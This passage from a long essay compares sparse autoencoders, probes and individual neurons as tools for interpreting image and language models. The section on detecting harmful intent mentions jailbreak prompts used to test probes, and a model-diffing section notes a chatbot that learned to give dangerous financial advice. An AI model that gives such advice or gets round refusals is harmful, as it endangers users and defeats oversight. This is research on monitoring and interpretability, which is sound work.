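In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

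Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less certain than reported, though chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

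Other explanations are harder to exclude. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves. When teaching the weaker AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues compared each concept's examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters. They call the human study a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives modest evidence that a superhuman system can contain concepts unfamiliar to the best human experts, and that those experts can learn some of them.

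### The goal of a full inventory

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah explains why finding only some of a model's concepts might not be enough. For safety, people would like to establish claims such as "this model will never manipulate us". Such a claim covers every possible input, including ones unlike anything in the tests. Machine learning usually measures average performance on a sample. Nobody can check every input, but researchers with a complete list of features could check the list instead. Elhage and colleagues sketched the same idea earlier, in their work on toy models. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

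To see why completeness matters, suppose a company wants to know whether its fish classifier relies on anything besides fish. The company can confirm that it does by finding one latent for fingers and evidence that the classifier uses it. But to rule this out, the company would have to examine everything the classifier represents and know that it had missed nothing.

No existing dictionary comes close to a complete inventory of a model's concepts. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Even a dictionary that explained 99% could miss a feature that is rare or weak but important. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for revealing unexpected concepts, but it cannot show that a model lacks a particular concept.

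### Growing with computing power

A probe needs a new set of examples for each concept, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that a dictionary needs training only once to yield millions of candidates. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Over the range they tested, the training loss fell roughly as a power law with the amount of computation, so each doubling of computation reduced the loss by a similar proportion. They caution that the loss is only a proxy for finding interpretable features.

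Annotation faces obstacles besides cost. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on work at Google DeepMind, argues that labels are missing in exactly the cases where the risk is highest. As systems become more capable, it becomes easier to measure their performance than to explain it. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if none of them knows the right answer.

People still have to interpret the concepts that an autoencoder finds without labels. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million images and obtained about 58,000 live latents. Some represented familiar concepts such as golden retrievers, but others represented image borders, compression artefacts and "there being two of something", which few people would have thought to test for. At one minute per latent, one person would need about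 six months of full-time work to interpret them all. Daujotas published the collection partly so that others could help explore it.

One solution is to let AI models describe the latents. Olah accepts that this may be necessary, but worries about whether people could trust the auditing model. He also hopes that features come in families, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation, so that people could understand a whole family at once. More computing power can produce more candidates, but someone or something trustworthy still has to interpret them.

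### Does the argument favour sparse autoencoders?

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some label-free method is needed, not that it should be a sparse autoencoder. The CLIP concepts in Olah's call for proposals came from reading individual neurons. Schut and colleagues found their chess concepts with a different kind of optimisation, and Klindt and colleagues found interpretable directions in an image classifier by clustering its activations.

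Sparse autoencoders have an advantage when the goal is to list a model's concepts. They search for many concepts at once and can learn more directions than a layer has neurons, and their reconstruction error gives at least a rough indication of how much is missing. A list of clusters alone does not show how to rebuild an activation from several concepts that occur together.

Sparse autoencoders do not fully meet Olah's requirement to avoid prior assumptions. They do not assume which concepts a model has, but they do assume that each concept corresponds to a direction and that few concepts are active at once. If a model stores something in another form, using more computing power may produce a longer list of concepts that still omits it.

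### Is there a finite list to find?

Trying to complete an inventory of features makes sense only if there is a definite list of them. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who works on sparse autoencoders, calls this view the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model represents everything relevant to its computation as directions, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough inventory would describe the whole model. Smith thinks that many models represent many things as directions, but doubts that directions account for everything in their computation.

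One of his objections is that it's unclear what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one item or a hundred breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate item or a combination of "dog" with something else. He gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary could list the six colours and shapes, or all nine combinations, such as "red circle".

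Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each image shows one shape in one colour at strength 1. Both dictionaries then reconstruct every activation exactly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per image | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The combinations have a penalty of 1.41 because the sum of two perpendicular arrows of length 1 has length √2. Given enough latents, training would therefore favour the nine combinations, although the model in this example represents six things. The longer list would look sparser, but it would hide that the model represents colour and shape separately.

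Smith also argues that a system can know something without representing it as an item anywhere. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search, in which case no single activation contains the reason. Image models may have knowledge of this kind too. Olah describes how, in InceptionV1, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector are positive at the bottom of the car and not elsewhere. The network thus uses the fact that wheels are at the bottom, but that fact is in the arrangement of its weights, so a dictionary of activations could contain both "wheel" and "car" and still omit it.

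Defenders of the inventory can reply that a list of features was never meant to replace the study of how features connect, and Olah's programme includes both. That answers the point about wheels, but it concedes that a list alone cannot guarantee anything about a model. Feature families help with the dog breeds, since a family can contain both the general concept and its variants, but somebody still has to find the right way to organise them. Smith does not reject the method, and concludes that researchers can still use dictionaries to find examples of worrying or unexpected features, even if there is no complete list, but cannot infer that a model is safe because they have reached the end of the list.

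### One objective, many solutions

The colours and shapes are one example of a general problem. Without labels, several answers may satisfy the training objective, and the method may return the wrong one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the Google DeepMind talk, showed how serious this can be for a method called contrast-consistent search.

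The method tries to find out what a language model knows without relying on its answers. It takes a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then trains a probe on the two activations. If the probe detects truth, its outputs for the two copies, *p*_yes and *p*_no, should behave like probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them should be close to zero. The loss for each question is

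[*p*_yes − (1 − *p*_no)]² + min(*p*_yes, *p*_no)²

But properties other than truth also have this structure. For example, a probe could output *p*_yes = 1 and *p*_no = 0 for questions containing the letter "z", and the reverse for all others. Both terms would then be zero for every question, so a detector for the letter "z" would achieve a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions. They did not prove that training will find such solutions.

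Their experiments showed that it can. They took film reviews that a language model had to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods then did no better than chance at identifying the reviews' sentiment. The two other methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search. In another experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, who always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned to predict Alice's answers instead of the correct ones.

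This result does not transfer directly to sparse autoencoders, because they are not trained to find one particular concept. A latent for "Banana" would belong in the dictionary, as would latents for sentiment and for Alice's opinion. The problem returns when someone tries to identify the latent that represents what the model itself believes. One proposal is to examine each candidate, on the grounds that only a few would behave like beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because it is useful for a language model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups.

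In image models, it is similarly hard to tell a latent for fish from one for fingers when the training pictures usually contain both. The images that activate a latent most strongly may not show which it is, so researchers need pictures that show one without the other, or experiments that change the latent. Both involve a hypothesis about what the latent might represent. Label-free discovery can therefore suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, but confirming them usually requires the kind of targeted test it was meant to replace.

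Farquhar and colleagues point out that labelled methods also face a problem, because they need accurate labels even for systems that know more than people do. The researchers leave open whether labelled or unlabelled methods face the greater difficulty.

### Concepts that nobody recognises

One objection is that a method might find a genuine concept that people still cannot understand. The more a model's concepts differ from ours, the stronger the case for discovering them without labels, but the less likely we are to recognise them in a dictionary.

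Schut and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They described some of their chess concepts but warned that the descriptions might not capture them fully. For one concept, they admitted that it was not immediately clear what the two example puzzles had in common. To learn more, they mapped how that concept related to named chess ideas, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces.

They reply that people can learn a concept from examples before they can name it, as the grandmasters may have done. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are a simpler precedent. They puzzled researchers at first but turned out to be easy to describe. However, the chess study used some of the strongest players in the world, and concepts chosen because they could be taught to another AI system. For an image model's concepts, there may be no comparable experts and nothing like a correct move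 to show whether someone has learned them.

An unrecognised latent could still be a useful warning that a model relies on something unfamiliar, but it could also be an artefact of the autoencoder's training that corresponds to nothing in the model. With thousands of such latents, an auditor would need some other way to decide which to investigate.

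## The case for starting from concepts people can name

An auditor with thousands of unexplained latents has to work out what each one means. Supervised methods avoid this because a person first chooses a concept and collects examples of it, then looks for it in the model. The concept is already defined, so nobody has to guess what a result is about. Anyone can also measure success on labelled examples that the method has not seen, whereas there is no comparable test for a dictionary.

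Many practical questions are also about concepts people can already name. In one well-known collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches appear next to harmless moles. A hospital that wants to know whether its cancer classifier relies on these patches has little use for 50,000 other candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder.

### How a probe works

The usual supervised tool is the probe. To build one for stripes, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, runs them through the frozen model and stores one layer's activation *x* for each image. The probe has a list of weights *w*, one per neuron, and a bias *b*. It turns each activation into a probability that the image contains stripes:

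*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise −log *p* on the striped images and −log(1 − *p*) on the others. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. A striped image adds 4.6 to the loss if the probe gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.01 if the probe gives it 0.99. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. On a layer with 768 neurons, the probe has 769 numbers to learn, compared with about 75 million for an autoencoder with 49,152 latents.

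A common score for probes is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random example of the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A clear definition does not guarantee that the probe has learned the concept. If every striped image shows a zebra on grass, a probe that detects grass instead of stripes will still score well. Even a probe that detects stripes shows only that the layer contains this information, not that the model uses it.

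### Network Dissection and concept activation vectors

Researchers were testing image models for named concepts well before sparse autoencoders became popular. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compares neurons with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked where about 1,200 colours, textures, objects and other concepts appear. For each neuron, the method finds the image regions where it is most active. It then scores each concept by dividing the area where the neuron's regions and the concept's marked regions overlap by the total area they cover together. If the neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, the regions marked "lamp" cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The neuron is named after its best-scoring concept if the score is high enough. The method can't name a neuron whose concept is missing from Broden, and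 it can miss a concept that the network spreads over several neurons.

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which can point in any direction in a model's activation space. The vector for stripes is the list of weights of a probe that separates striped images from random ones. To check whether a classifier uses the concept, they calculated for each picture of a zebra whether a small step along the stripes direction would raise the classifier's score for "zebra". They used the share of pictures where the score would rise to measure how much stripes matter to the class. They repeated the calculation with directions learned from random sets of images, to rule out results that any direction would give.

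### Detecting harmful intent

The strongest evidence for probes comes from language models, not image models. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoder latents could help detect users who want a chatbot to do something harmful. They expected latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful latents should capture harmful intent itself, while an ordinary probe could also pick up accidental features of its training examples.

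The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and the final test had 3,850 of different kinds. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks in the final test did not appear in training. The final test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

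An ordinary probe on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model reached an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

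The autoencoder had also lost some of the relevant information. Training ordinary probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered the AUC by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. The dictionary may have missed important directions, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. A dictionary with separate latents for dogs, cats and rabbits has the same problem with "pet", because no single latent detects it, while a probe can combine all three directions into one.

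The latents did help the team find a flaw in the training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team noticed this because one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. They corrected the data before the final comparison, so the probe's near-perfect score partly depended on the autoencoder.

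Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. They say the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this. They also cite failures in other groups' work on steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the lack of convincing successes. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

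### Probing on 113 data sets

A single task could be unusually hard for autoencoders, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison across 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and the names of basketball players. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on those.

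For most comparisons they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on the test data. They calculated how well this practitioner would do with five standard methods, and again with autoencoder probes added. This prevents autoencoders from getting credit for wins that nobody could have predicted. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary one.

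| Condition | What changed | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | nothing | slightly worse; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful improvement |
| Unequal groups | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | no meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the labels flipped | no meaningful improvement |
| Unfamiliar test data | 8 tasks with, for example, translated text | worse than the ordinary probe |

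A plausible description of a latent can be misleading. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anyone who had looked only at English examples would have thought it represented living rooms.

The result also depends on which method the autoencoder is compared with. An earlier test at Anthropic, on a single data set, found a slight advantage for autoencoders when it used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the autoencoder's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probe learn which words to focus on. A comparison on image models would also need a probe that can learn which patch tokens to focus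 on, because a small object may show up in only a few of them.

Such a comparison is still needed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used six image classification data sets to compare sparse autoencoders with a new dictionary method, whose main advantage is more consistent results between training runs. The new method detected the classes about as well as the best autoencoders, but this doesn't show how either compares with a good probe. There is no obvious reason why autoencoders should do better on images than on language, though the language results can't rule it out.

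Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes what these experiments show about autoencoders. Marks thinks even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that work much better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar. The results are therefore good evidence about which tool to use to detect a chosen concept, but weaker evidence about whether latents match a model's own concepts.

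### Acting on known concepts, discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but deny that they count against the main purpose of autoencoders. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, they distinguish tasks in which a concept is the input, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks in which it is the output, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. They argue that autoencoders have failed at the first kind of task and succeeded at the second.

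They have a plausible explanation for this. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on the activation has an advantage. But a probe cannot produce a list of concepts to investigate. Errors also matter less in discovery, because a researcher can check each hypothesis afterwards. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and count their clicks, even if the latent misses some of those headlines.

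However, the evidence in the 2025 paper is thin. It rests mainly on two large negative studies and two positive ones, which Peng and colleagues sorted into categories after the results were known. One of the positive studies, on headlines and political speeches, is their own. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they keep the distinction but remove from the title the warning against acting on known concepts.

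The two kinds of task are also less separate than the argument requires. If a dictionary has no usable latent for harmful intent, someone who had never heard of harmful intent could not have discovered it there either. Peng and colleagues could answer that the model may not have this concept. A commenter on the DeepMind post imagined that the model might instead represent "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always agrees with the human concept but differs in some cases. A probe trained on human labels would then be better at finding harmful prompts, while the latent would describe the model more accurately. This is possible, but without independent evidence that the model uses the variant, this answer could excuse almost any failure.

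Jørgensen and Hansen also found that labels can make latents more useful for known concepts. Their *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used tags from an internet forum to choose latents that would make a language model write about a given topic. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as a standard method of retraining the model, although asking the model for the topic worked better. Some of the earlier failures may have come from choosing the wrong latents.

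Some concepts fall between known and unknown because people can name them but cannot isolate them with labelled data. Marks considers these more important than complete surprises. His example is a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If nearly all the nurses in the data are women and nearly all the professors are men, labels cannot separate gender from profession. But a researcher who recognises the latents for gender can switch them off. Marks admits that this case was easier than it had seemed, because deleting gendered words later turned out to work well.

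### A test that could refute the distinction

The claim that autoencoders are good at discovery needs to be tested by comparing them with other methods, a test they failed on known concepts. Researchers could plant an unusual cue in an image model's training data, hide it from several teams, and give each team a different method and the same budget. If the teams with autoencoders found the cue no more often than the others, that would be evidence against the claim.

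The closest experiments so far use text, and their results conflict. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In another task, comparing different chatbots' answers, autoencoders found larger differences than a language model did, at between an eighth and half of the cost.

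But as with probing, the apparent advantage of autoencoders in comparing chatbots shrank when the competing method was improved. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that the improved method, which uses only language models, did about as well as autoencoders. Both methods detected that one chatbot had learned to give dangerous financial advice, but only the method without an autoencoder detected that this chatbot's answers had also shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither detected that another chatbot assumed its users were women, though this assumption never appeared in the answers examined.

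*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders trained without labels find latents in the image model DINOv3 that match objects people have labelled. The autoencoders beat clustering and two other standard ways of decomposing activations on almost every measure. This is encouraging, but the objects were familiar, and the comparison did not include a probe or a language model.

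Other methods can also find unexpected things in images. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a model that describes pictures in words. On almost 30,000 skin photographs, it produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being told about the calibration patches. *UNBOX* (2026) looks for misleading cues in a classifier using only its output probabilities, not its activations. Autoencoders' advantage in discovery remains unproven unless they beat methods like these. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that advantage. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

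### Adding named concepts to the dictionary

Some researchers try to get the benefits of both approaches by training autoencoders with some concepts fixed in advance. One reason to do this is that an ordinary autoencoder may miss many of the concepts people want to use. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary autoencoder with 65,536 latents on CLIP and named each latent after the best-fitting concept from a list. The names covered 96% of the Broden concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, and 28% of 20,000 common English words.

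These figures partly reflect the naming procedure. Each latent gets exactly one name, so a concept counts as missing if it is always the second-best match, which is more likely when a list contains near-synonyms. A latent also gets a name even when nothing on the list fits it well. And many common words have no clear visual meaning. Still, a large dictionary is clearly not guaranteed to contain the concept a user cares about.

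To fill the gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues deleted more than half of the latents and added new ones for missing concepts from one of the lists. Training pushes each new latent to match CLIP's score for how well an image fits the concept's name, and the old and new latents together have to reconstruct the activation. No person labels any images. On a separate measure of how well latents match their names, the average rose from 0.154 to 0.244. The remaining old latents already averaged 0.238, so more than 90% of the improvement came from deleting bad latents. The new latents averaged 0.323, which shows that the training worked for them.

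*AlignSAE* (2025) similarly reserves some latents in a language model's dictionary for chosen concepts and leaves 10,000 or more free for everything else. *CASL* (2026) first trains an ordinary autoencoder on an image generator and only then uses labels to connect some of its latents to human concepts, so the labels cannot change the dictionary the autoencoder learned.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) start from a list of attributes, such as hair colour, pose and location, so their method cannot discover attributes that are not on the list. They used the list to write about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and gave each attribute its own block of ten numbers. The blocks for attributes missing from a prompt are always zero, so the description is sparse by design. Replacing the brown-hair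 block with the blond-hair block changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they checked, including ones with combinations of attributes absent from training, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

Hybrids can also lose discoveries, though less obviously. When CLIP supplies the labels, a latent named "mansion" represents whatever CLIP associates with that word, so its meaning is less certain than if a person had defined it. Deleting latents is a bigger problem. Kulkarni and colleagues kept only latents that matched a name on the list and that, when turned up, made an image-describing model produce that name. A latent for something like InceptionV1's high-low frequency boundary would probably fail both tests and be deleted.

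## The case that the network's own neurons are the right units

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because so many neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata was one of the first to describe those neurons and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks he misread them. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that a network's neurons are already its legible parts and don't need to be untangled first. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work inside, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Under this thesis, a neuron can respond to several things, as long as people can understand how they belong together.

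If the network's own neurons are the right units, much of what an autoencoder does is unnecessary. The neurons come with the network, so there is no dictionary to train, no sparsity penalty to tune and no reconstruction error. Two researchers who study the same model study the same neurons. The list of neurons is also finite, which matters to anyone who wants a full inventory of the units.

### The old evidence, reread

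The essay revisits two examples from *Zoom In*. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, 高 (2026) describes how Cammarata's team reinterpreted them.

On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face activates it, and so do a jet of flame, the pointed front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Balls, wheels and round faces lower its value. The team blames the original mistake on the synthesised images. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so a procedure that adjusts pixels to raise the neuron's activation can produce whiskers and fur even if the neuron detects a shape. The team therefore constrained the procedure to follow how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most.

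This undercuts the earlier argument, because Olah and colleagues had relied on the synthesised whiskers and car fronts to rule out a shared property. But the V-shape reading needs its own tests. If it is right, plain drawings of a V should activate the neuron, and a cat's face that looks round should not. The curve detectors passed tests of this kind. The V-shape reading also has to account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues reported.

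In the other example, the next layer spreads a car detector's signal over several dog neurons. *Zoom In* presented this as a sign of superposition, with the car stored in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was also the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. According to 高, his team used automated agents to trace the signal and cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides. Both a dog's face and a car seen from the front fit that description. The signal then continues to both the car and the dog classes.

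If the new account is right, the best-known hint of superposition in a real image model no longer counts as evidence for it. Superposition could still exist, though. Gorton's autoencoders, for instance, found curve detectors in the original InceptionV1 at angles that no single neuron covered.

### How a neuron grows

Cammarata argues that most of what looked like arbitrary packing is recursive generalization, his term for a neuron starting with one meaning and developing others from it during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but following it through training would show the reason for each step.

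高 gives a visual example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. Pairing rapeseed flowers with broccoli seems odd unless one knows the steps between them.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
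| Things that share a neuron | often unrelated | linked by a series of small steps |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | more unrelated things per neuron | broader concepts per neuron |
| What a researcher has to do | untangle the neurons first | read them directly and follow the branches |

"Linked by a series of small steps" is a loose standard. Colour, shape, setting and association all count as links, so an inventive person could probably connect rapeseed to most things. The explanation is much more convincing when somebody observes the steps in saved copies of the network from different points in training. Cammarata says he did this after retraining the original InceptionV1. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them expand to neighbouring concepts. A useful control would be to show people random pairs of concepts mixed in with pairs that share a neuron, and test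 whether they can link the random pairs equally well.

### A more legible InceptionV1

The early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata trained a version of the same size, on the same data, with newer architectural features that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable, which is the essay's main result for image models. He blames the uninterpretable neurons in the original on design flaws that made the later layers "overflow", and on weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were.

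He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Recursive generalization predicts this pattern, whereas superposition predicts that the small network would start to combine cars with unrelated things.

The essay's summary gives the percentage of "easily interpretable" neurons without a scoring rule, and Cammarata, who proposed the hypothesis and trained the networks, made the judgment himself. This is weaker evidence than the blind sorting of images he did for the curve detectors. He has put the new network online for anyone to browse, so outsiders could run a similar test. They could describe each neuron based on some of its images, then ask other people to use the description to predict the neuron's response to new images. A fair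 comparison with sparse autoencoders would apply the same test to latents from an autoencoder trained on the same layer.

Even if the percentage is correct, it applies to a network that somebody retrained with a better design. People who need to audit an existing model have to work with the architecture it already has.

### From 480 neurons to 10

A network may pack unrelated things into one neuron only when it runs short of neurons. To test this, Cammarata reduced one early layer of InceptionV1, called 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because information can't bypass it. All 10 neurons turned out to be interpretable, but each covered more than a neuron in the original layer. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

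This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces unrelated mixtures. It may not count against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it, because their toy networks packed features together only when the features were rare, and otherwise dropped the less important ones. Curves and edges occur in nearly every photograph, so the theory may not predict much packing in an early layer. The same experiment in a late layer, where features such as "violin" are rare, would be a harder test for Cammarata's view. It would also help to know how much accuracy the network lost, because a large loss could mean that it dropped features it would otherwise have had to pack.

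The Leiphone report adds that sparse autoencoder features responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did, and suggests that many supposedly disentangled features may be artefacts. This would be a serious problem for autoencoders, but breadth depends heavily on how researchers train them. An autoencoder that uses more than a thousand latents for every patch will have latents that respond to a broad range of inputs.

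### Neurons in language models

Most of the newer evidence comes from language models, which are transformers, and the word "neuron" can be ambiguous in a transformer. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP. In the "Base" vision transformer, the MLP takes the 768 numbers of a token, computes 3,072 new ones and applies a nonlinear function to each separately. It then turns the result back into 768 numbers and adds them to the residual stream, the main channel that runs through the model. Cammarata and his colleagues use "neuron" only for the 3,072 numbers in the middle.

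Earlier attempts to interpret individual neurons in language models went badly. A rater for Bricken and colleagues scored the interpretability of neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, automated descriptions worked for about 1.7% of neurons by the most generous measure. Cammarata now treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for strongly positive values and one for strongly negative ones. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. His team does not yet understand 2–4% of them.

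Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the choice of threshold. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include steam engines and stories of other voyages. Whether that counts as one concept or three is partly a matter of taste, and he says he would rather not reduce the question to a single score.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides its neurons into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on the strong activations. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use it,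 and sorted these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which other models then used in tests. From the description alone, a judge could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a description as vague as "places in America" would do well for a Colorado neuron. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The descriptions also helped in writing texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection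 of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They ask what a neuron does in the model's computation and treat the similarity of the inputs that activate it as secondary. This change of question may matter more than the percentages they report.

A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can still have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of a Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once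 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The "John" neuron has one effect, but an auditor may still care about the difference between hackers and evangelists. Describing neurons by their outputs makes them look cleaner partly because it leaves the rest of the model to distinguish the contexts. For image models, the equivalent would be to examine what a neuron contributes to the final label or embedding, as well as which pictures activate it.

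### The replies

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

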